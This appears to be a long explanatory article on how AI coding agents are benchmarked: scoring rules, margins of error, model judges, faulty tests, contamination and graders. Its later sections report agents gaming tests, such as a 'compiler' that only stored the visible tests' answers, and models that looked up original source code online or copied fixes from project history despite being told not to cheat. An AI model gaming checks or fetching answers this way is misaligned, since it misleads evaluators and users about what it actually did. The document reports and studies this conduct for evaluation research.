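| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages at all, and learned about 2% of the requirements they held.

### Is communication or implementation to blame?

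To separate the two, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both models' pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed more assignments.

GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of the tests in the ordinary version and about 21% when it had the full requirements in writing. Missing information therefore explains a substantial part of the failures, but less than half. The 16-point difference may even overstate the effect of communication, because an agent that doesn't have to ask questions has more of its eight hours left for programming.

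The researchers found a similar split in Claude Opus 5.5's runs. Cornelißen reports that the agent knew the requirement in 56% of the failed tests that they could trace to one.

The unchanged number of completed assignments shows that better communication alone is not enough for these two models, but it doesn't show that communication is unimportant. Suppose an agent fails four tests in an assignment, two because it never learned a requirement and two because of programming mistakes. Full requirements would fix only the first two and perfect programming only the other two, so the assignment would fail either way. The experiment also doesn't show that better programming alone would be enough. Claude obtained only 64% of the requirements that its colleagues held, which suggests that it would not be.

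The sample is also small. Eight successes in 101 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Claude usually knew whom to ask, sending 93% of its first questions on a topic to the colleague responsible. But when a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases. It also lost track of its own work, and 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as finished failed their tests. Because these mistakes in keeping track of requirements affect both communication and implementation, the two are harder to separate than the control experiment implies. The detailed analysis covers only one model, though, and the colleagues were played by a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so people might have answered differently or reminded the agent without being asked.

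Other benchmarks score understanding the requirements separately from building the software. *SWE-Clar* (2026) builds 100 tasks from freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client. A set of questions then checks whether the agent understood what the client wanted, and tests check whether the software works.

*SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) scores agents separately on following a team's procedure, such as obtaining the required approval, and on resolving the issue. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the procedure in 78.4% of scenarios but resolved the issue in only 35.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the procedure in 47.2% and resolved the issue in 20.8%. The much older DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the procedure about as often (53.2%) but resolved fewer issues (13.6%).

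As another comparison, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on office work without programming. Its 56 simulated workdays with 15 colleagues combine routine duties with a project that depends on other people. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without a prohibited action, so at least one current model can often coordinate with simulated colleagues for a full day. Thirteen of the models completed fewer than 20%.

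## How finished work is scored

On SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 7 of the 101 assignments in the same runs.

### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability 0.9. Its partial score averages 90%, but it meets all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger agents.

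| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average partial score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

The success rate hardly changes while an agent improves from 50% to 70% on each requirement, so a benchmark that reports only this rate can miss a lot of early progress. Near the top, the partial score is less informative than the success rate. It rises by 5 points between the third and fourth rows, while the number of finished programs rises by about 70%.

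Partial credit misleads most when the requirements an agent meets are of little use without the one it misses. A late-fee program could score 80% for reading its files, printing a tidy report and displaying its help text, yet charge every borrower the wrong amount. The choice of score can also affect how models compare. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai's model of the same name was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 on single requirements for web pages but clearly behind on complete tasks.

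Some benchmarks use a rule between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) has agents build web applications from plain descriptions. Each application has 6 to 23 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the application's score is the share of workflows that pass. Steps that succeed in one workflow therefore can't make another workflow pass. But the rule ignores which step failed, so a workflow with ten steps, which is about the average, can pass even if the failed step is the payment.

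The scoring rule matters even more when an agent works through a series of requests. In *EvoWeb*, agents extend each of 32 web applications through ten requests. Claude Fable 5 ranks first of 14 models under both of the following rules, but Qwen3.8 ranks eighth when every request counts equally and second when credit stops after the first imperfect result. Its second place is tentative because it ran only once and the scores just below it are close.

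### Separate scores for progress and damage

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for how much of the request an agent completed and whether it broke anything. The researchers started with 958 university programming assignments and 50 tasks from research and engineering work, removed those that Codex could already do or that were hard to grade, and kept 20. The average task would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes.

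For both the new requirements and the existing behaviour, the benchmark gives a step score (the share of checks passed) and a pass rate (the share of attempts that passed every check). The table gives percentages for three of the nine agents, each of which attempted every task three times.

| Agent | Step score, new requirements | Met every new requirement | Broke nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
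| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 50.7 | 20.0 | 78.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 44.1 | 18.3 | 86.7 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 in OpenHands | 25.3 | 11.7 | 88.3 | 5.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 broke existing behaviour least often of the nine agents. Feng and colleagues suggest that this was because it changed little, and its other results support that explanation. It met every new requirement in seven of 60 attempts, and broke something in four of those seven. Claude Opus 4.6 met every new requirement in 12 attempts and broke something in two of them. These counts are small, but they show why a low rate of breakage means little on its own, since an agent that did nothing would never break anything.

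Step scores are almost useless for measuring damage, because a single broken test barely changes an average over many. All nine agents scored above 98% on existing behaviour, including Claude Opus 4.6, which broke something in 13 of its 60 attempts.

For new requirements, step scores help separate near misses from attempts that made little progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 30% in 38% of its attempts. In another 12%, it scored between 80% and 100% but did not finish. Feng and colleagues conclude that most failures happen early in a task. That is plausible where each step depends on the one before, but a low step score shows only how many checks failed, not when the agent went wrong.

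### Several attempts at the same task

When an agent has made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, evaluators can estimate two different things about a smaller number of attempts, *k*:

*pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)*

*all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. Many papers write the second measure as pass^k.

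Suppose an agent made five attempts and two succeeded. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts, and only one contains no successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. There are also ten ways to choose two attempts, and only one contains both successes, so all-2 success is 1/10 = 0.1.

Pass@k measures how often at least one of an agent's *k* attempts at a problem works. This is useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues introduced the formula with HumanEval in 2021, and one of their models solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the hidden tests to choose an attempt, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability.

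All-k success measures how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. This matters more to someone who plans to give an agent the same kind of job repeatedly without checking each result.

Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler way to estimate pass@3, using only the agent's overall success rate, is biased and gives too low an answer on average. The agent above succeeded 40% of the time, so this method would estimate its chance of at least one success in three tries as 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78.

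The gap between the two measures can be wide on real tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a small open coding model, ten times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and an all-5 success of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. On operations-research problems, *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hardest tasks at least once in three attempts, but only one of them all three times.

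Neither measure covers an agent that learns the test results between attempts. On LongCLI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 25% of tasks at least once in three separate attempts, and 55% when it could see what had failed and try again.

### Margins of error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work that its builders could have chosen. If an agent solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, trying each once, the standard error of its success rate is

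*SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)*

GPT-6.1 Sol solved about 58% of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. The standard error of that score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 66), or 0.061, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±12 points. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate from 46% to 70% on tasks of this kind. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

Comparisons between two agents can be more precise than this if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose one agent solves five more of the 66 tasks than another. If their results differ only on those five tasks, the lead is fairly good evidence that the first agent is better. If the first agent solved 15 tasks that the second missed, and the second solved 10 that the first missed, the lead could easily be due to chance.

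Running each task five times produces 330 results, and putting *N* = 330 into the formula would shrink the margin to about ±5 points. This is a mistake if the aim is to predict performance on new tasks, because the benchmark still has only 66 of them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

*variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N*

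*R* is the number of runs, *σ_b²* measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task, and *μ_w* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 short programming problems and ran each model five times with each of two prompts. Treating every run as a new problem made the margins of error about half as wide as they should have been. With the correct margins, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to rank. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the typical model's margin by only 14%, because on 80% of the problems a model got the same result all five times.

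Those models wrote each program in a single reply, without tools, and agents' results seem to vary more between runs. Figures from Bjarnason and colleagues imply that DeepSWE-preview had the same result in all five attempts on about 63% of tasks, and that Devstral 2, a stronger model, did so on about 73%. Extra runs should therefore help somewhat more with agents, though they can't replace new tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) handles repeated runs correctly by averaging the three attempts at each task before calculating the error across tasks.

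Readers need to check which kind of margin of error a leaderboard reports. The top scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, around 87%, have margins of less than 2 points, but a single run on 89 tasks would have a margin of ±7 points. The published margins can therefore measure only how much the score would change if the agent repeated the same tasks.

That narrower margin is the right one for deciding whether a change to a harness helped on a fixed set of tasks, but detecting a small gain can still take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Scores can vary even with the model's temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make it give the same answer every time. DeepSWE-preview's score ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten such runs in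 one harness.

### FrontierCode: would a maintainer accept the change?

A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether maintainers would accept the code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The first version of the benchmark, released in June, had 150 tasks from 36 projects.

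Each task has a weighted rubric with blockers, like those that Vrdoljak and colleagues use in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Here failing a blocker, which means that the maintainer would reject the change, reduces the score to zero instead of capping it. An attempt that clears every blocker counts as a pass. A rubric for the library's euro report might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Blocker? |
|---|---|---|
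| The total in euros is correct | 0.4 | Yes |
| Existing calls to `fee_report` still work | 0.3 | Yes |
| The agent's own tests cover euros | 0.2 | No |
| The code reuses the existing rounding function | 0.1 | No |

An agent that misses only the last criterion scores 0.9, but one that breaks the existing calls scores zero, even though it has met criteria worth 0.7.

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes several checks. One, as in SWT-Bench, runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail. Another limits how many files and lines the agent may change. A language model can also adjust the hidden tests to match the names in the agent's code.

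Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a second correct solution to check that the rubric isn't too rigid. An AI agent also looks for ways to cheat, and a researcher reviews the task. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over older benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as the reduction in wrong solutions accepted compared with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and in another as covering correct solutions rejected as well.

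Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results at release, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Each smaller set is part of the larger ones, so these scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The low headline figure of 13.4% is therefore due as much to the selection of tasks as to the model's ability.

Version 2.0 came out in October 2026 with 43% more blockers and tasks from 55% more projects. Cognition also put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports negative fees in the library program's monthly report, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in the similar code that produces borrowers' receipts.

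These criteria test an ability that detailed instructions hide, but they depend heavily on the maintainer's judgement. An agent also loses credit for changing more than it should, so it has to guess which unrequested changes the maintainer would want. The maintainers did at least set the criteria more carefully than if they had copied them from the project's history. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, often because reviewers found cases the original had missed.

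The table gives each model's score at its best effort setting, in per cent, and the fall between versions in points.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
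| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Adding blockers would have this effect even if no single criterion were harder. An agent that clears each blocker 95% of the time gets past all seven in 70% of attempts and past all ten in 60%. For an agent that clears each one 80% of the time, the figures are 21% and 11%, a much larger proportional drop. The new version also requires larger changes, so the scores can't show how much of the fall is due to thoroughness.

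Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and coding models, including SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in how the benchmark ranks them. SWE-2 came third of these eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, results that don't suggest favouritism. But The Context points out that Cognition kept the first version's tasks private, so outsiders couldn't check the rubrics, and such checks matter more for a benchmark based on judgement than for most others.

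### How well model judges agree with experts

Running a program can't show whether its code is easy to read or follows a project's conventions, so many benchmarks use a language model to judge these qualities. In one method from Scale Labs, an agent explores the project and writes a weighted rubric. The rubric covers whether the edits meet the request, change only what the task needs, avoid shortcuts such as disabling tests, and produce code that will run. A second model then marks each criterion as pass or fail.

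Judges do fairly well when the rule is definite. For ProjDevBench, Lu and colleagues compared a model's decisions on whether programs broke explicit rules with the majority vote of expert reviewers. They matched 85.2% of the time. Some matches would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.71, which implies that *p_e* was about 49%. The observed agreement was therefore 71% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

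Model judges agree less with people on broader questions of quality. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) had model judges count problems of 18 kinds in revised code and compared the results with the average of two researchers' counts. The correlations ranged from 0.395 to 0.684, which the paper calls moderate to strong. Squaring them shows that the judges' counts accounted for only 16% to 47% of the variation in the researchers' counts.

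Model judges and human raters may differ partly because the raters themselves disagree about what good code is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore re-analyses three earlier studies of model judges, grouping the items by how much the raters agreed. A model's verdict is probably wrong if it contradicts a unanimous panel, but if the raters were split, it may match the minority view.

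### Grading an application in the browser

Vibe Code Bench and *EvoWeb* grade applications with a second agent that follows written steps in a browser, much as SWE-Marathon-Ext does.

The choice of grading model can decide the result. Tran and colleagues had people and four models grade the same 18 applications, step by step. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.7% to 86.4% agreement with the reviewers, but GPT-5.2 averaged only 36.1%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so GPT-5.2 must have erred consistently in some way. It cost 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for a Claude Sonnet model.

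With a good grader, most of the variation in scores comes from the agent that builds the application. Tran and colleagues graded the same applications five times and had three models build each application five times. Differences between builds accounted for 73.5% to 92.5% of the variance, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19.4% over five builds of each of six applications, while the set of its applications chosen for regrading averaged 37.6%.

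*EvoWeb* compared its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human engineers on 300 tests and found 87.7% agreement, with a kappa of 0.72. Agreement was 95.0% on the 261 tests that the engineers could judge from screenshots, but only 38.5% on the 39 for which they had to open the application. The grader's scores were also slightly too high on tests of whether a new feature works with older ones. It gave both these tests and tests of new features alone an average of 0.770, whereas the engineers gave them 0.720 and 0.775 respectively. The sample is small, but an error of this size could hide much of the extra difficulty of making features work together.

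Replacing the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with each of three models from other companies changed the scores more than the ranking. The average score over eight agents fell from 0.579 to as low as 0.457, but only two or three pairs of agents changed places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't favour its own work, since it ranked higher under all three other graders than under its own grading.

*WebCraftBench* (2026) checks its automatic grades against people's preferences between two applications built for the same request. The grades and preferences agreed on 85.3% of 197 pairs. People's preferences can reflect appearance as well as function, so this comparison doesn't directly test whether a grader interpreted a button correctly.

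The grader's abilities also limit what a benchmark can test. *EvoWeb* leaves out dragging, sliders, hovering and keyboard navigation because its grader works by clicking and typing, so the scores don't show whether agents can build those features.

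## Faulty tests, remembered solutions and gamed graders

Faulty tests can make an agent's score too low by rejecting correct programs, or too high by accepting wrong ones. A score can also be too high because the model saw the solution in training (contamination) or because the agent satisfied the grader without doing the work (test gaming, a form of reward hacking). Between them, SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, have had all of these problems.

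### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and the researchers behind SWE-bench made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some of the original tasks were impossible to solve as written. Software engineers checked 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that didn't match the issue, with three people reviewing each task independently. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and published the reviewers' notes on all 1,699.

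By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass, even for the best model or programmer.

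Over-strict tests, like those in the pylint task described earlier, were the most common fault and affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the instruction.

A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has this second fault. The library's function `nthroot_mod` looks for a number *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. The original programmer fixed this and two other reported problems in one pull request. The instruction describes only the missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three problems, so an agent that makes only the requested repair fails.

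The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a model often failed. Faulty tests are a common reason for failure, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's overall error rate to be relatively low. Because OpenAI selected tasks with frequent failures, its audit could find tests that reject correct programs but would mostly have missed tests so weak that wrong programs pass them.

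If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But in the SWE-at-Scale experiments of October 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash solved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15 and passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these tasks may be easier than the engineers thought, but a model could also pass them by remembering the original fix, which would supply the details that the instructions leave out.

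The benchmark's critics included one of its original authors, Mia Glaese of OpenAI. She and her colleague Olivia Watkins discussed the February 2026 decision to stop reporting its scores in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The data company Scale AI developed it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The tasks again come from the history of real projects, but they are longer, and some come from private repositories. On the 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

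OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation in July 2026. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of these tasks. In one, Codex-based agents ran the tests and searched the repositories for anything that would resolve an ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

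The faults fall into four types. The example of a misleading instruction comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the example of low coverage is the library program described earlier.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | Correct programs fail | The pylint tests require a function with a particular name |
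| Underspecified instruction | Correct programs fail | The sympy tests cover two problems that the instruction omits |
| Low coverage | Incomplete programs pass | With no test for a book 40 days late, a program without the $5.00 limit passes |
| Misleading instruction | Programs that follow it fail | An OpenLibrary task specifies one space, but the test expects two |

The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Weak tests are probably harder to notice because they produce no failed attempt to investigate, so a reviewer has to imagine a wrong program that would pass.

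OpenAI found faults in at least 16% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 27% to 34% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The headline figures, 59.4% for Verified and about 30% for Pro, make Pro look less faulty because the 59.4% is a share of hard tasks only.

Those faults also cast doubt on the rise to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Even if it passed all of the roughly 69 tasks whose main fault was low test coverage, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks whose main fault makes correct programs fail. Unless the faults were milder than the engineers thought, the model guessed the unstated requirements, remembered them or found them somewhere.

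Datacurve, another company, had reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. It found that the benchmark graded about a third of attempts wrongly, according to Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026). Both critics had commercial interests. Datacurve published its audit alongside a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and OpenAI published its audit in the week it released a new model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had also done badly on a version of SWE-Bench Pro. But OpenAI used independent engineers, which makes its result harder to dismiss.

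### Testing whether a model remembers the fix

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

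To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied. One model rated how much of each reply was new, and for the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the issue for at least some tasks.

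OpenAI published one example for each of the three models, and some are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of the Django login issue and supplied the file, the function and the condition `if username is None or password is None`. But Augustin's issue already contained that line, so the model may have remembered the issue without ever seeing the fix. The reply also differs from the real fix, although OpenAI describes it as exact. The model put the check too early in the function, before Django looks for a login name supplied under another label, such as an email address, so its version could reject valid logins on some sites.

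Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code before the fix was written. The reply shows that the model knew the old code well and could pick out the relevant part, which is useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the model knew the solution. The best evidence of a remembered solution comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only the task's identifier, it reproduced a new rule that stops Django usernames from ending in a line break, along with the correct line numbers.

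A model that can recite a fix when asked might not use it when working as an agent. Comparing benchmark tasks with similar tasks outside the benchmark is one way to look for an effect on performance. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified with other bug fixes from the same projects, matched for date, length and size. They gave a model the project's name and the issue, with no tools, and asked it to name up to three files that the fix would change. After they removed pairs in which either issue revealed a file name, 100 pairs remained.

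GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 64% and 57%. Contamination would produce gaps in this direction, but the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. A clear gap could also arise because OpenAI's reviewers chose the benchmark tasks partly for their clear descriptions. The lack of a gap wouldn't rule out contamination either, because the other fixes are also public and models may have trained on both sets. Yang, Qin and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce lines of the fix, but drew no conclusion because their automatic scorer had not proved reliable when compared with human judgements.

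Older benchmarks show a larger difference. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to their training data and their performance on the least similar ones. Problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

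### Private tasks, fresh tasks and new languages

Keeping tasks private prevents models from training on published copies, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. OpenAI and Datacurve could audit SWE-Bench Pro because 731 of its tasks are public. Ganhotra contrasts this with companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 4.6-point gain is due to faulty tests.

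For benchmarks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique text that lets developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. Neither would have fully protected SWE-bench, because the fixes are also in the projects' own repositories, which have no canary string.

Fresh tasks avoid this problem for a while. SWE-rebench tests about thirty models each month on issues from the month before, according to a talk by Badertdinov summarised by AI Engineer (2026). Screening by date makes it much less likely that a model has seen a task, but it may still have done so, for example if developers discussed the fix before the project merged it. Screening also doesn't improve the tests, because new pull requests, like old ones, contain tests written to check one particular change.

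Changing the programming language can also make a remembered solution less useful, though ProgramBench's experiment with this, described earlier, had mixed results. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents a revised version with 50 new tasks, argues that a model may have seen a program's code and still be unable to rebuild it by observing what it does. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to say what B is. The argument is plausible for large programs, and Epoch AI's memorisation screen for MirrorCode gives it some support. It is less reassuring for SWE-bench, where many fixes are only a few lines long and the issue is enough for a model to recall them.

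### Passing the visible tests

An agent that can see its tests may write a program that does little else than pass them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for data files to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a full description, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combine the same features. The measure is

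*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed*

One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might combine all three in one query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and these pieces could not pass information to one another.

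Another agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It submitted a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software directing the search kept the version that scored higher on the visible tests.

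Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they acknowledge that the agent that built the database did not set out to deceive anyone. An agent that tries to build everything in the description but makes mistakes on the harder queries also has a gap. The gap is better understood as a measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the agent intended.

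Almost every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers directed its search. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps. The gap grew with program size, and its 90th percentile (the level that one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

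Showing the agent harder tests sometimes helped. When the visible tests also combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. These tests seem to help an agent that could build the program properly but had no sign that its parts didn't work together, and to help less when the agent can't build the program at all.

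### Looking up the answer

ProgramBench normally blocks internet access. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models full access and told them not to cheat. Nine model judges then read the record of each attempt, and the researchers flagged a task if most of them saw a violation. They flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most of these cases, the agent had looked up the original program's source code.

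The exact rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the first three models. GPT-5 mini's rate may be low because it gave up before it looked for anything, rather than because it was honest. In the ordinary runs it averaged 15 calls per task, compared with 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking the internet was safer than relying on judges to catch cheating.

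Agents without internet access can still copy the answer if it is already in their environment. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* confirms that the original set-up left this history accessible. The Center blocked access in its own version of the benchmark, but warns that its changes may not prevent every exploit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for the older benchmark, with no network access and no project history from after the issue.

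The order of the leading agents changed when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but 64 to 84 on the other tests. One explanation is that it copied less than its rivals. Cursor's experiment, which blocked access to the internet and the project's history, is consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1, according to Hyrax (2026), a company blog that relies on another site's summary. But Artificial Analysis had used a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, which probably had a higher proportion of faulty tasks than the full benchmark, so copying may not explain the whole change.

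Terminal-Bench 4.1's builders have repaired tests that rejected valid solutions. Under Artificial Analysis' current *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a model also reads the full record of every passing attempt on the benchmark, and the attempt scores zero if the agent tampered with the grading or got the solution from elsewhere. The agent may read a library's documentation. It may also search for the solution, as long as it finds nothing and then works out the answer itself. The ProgramBench experiment suggests that judges will often find these distinctions hard to apply.

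Sometimes the harness leaks the answer without any misconduct by the agent. Yang, Qin and colleagues examined nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers several kinds of agent work, and confirmed that in four of them benchmark material had leaked into places such as the prompts or worked examples. Three of the leaks were still present in the versions they examined.

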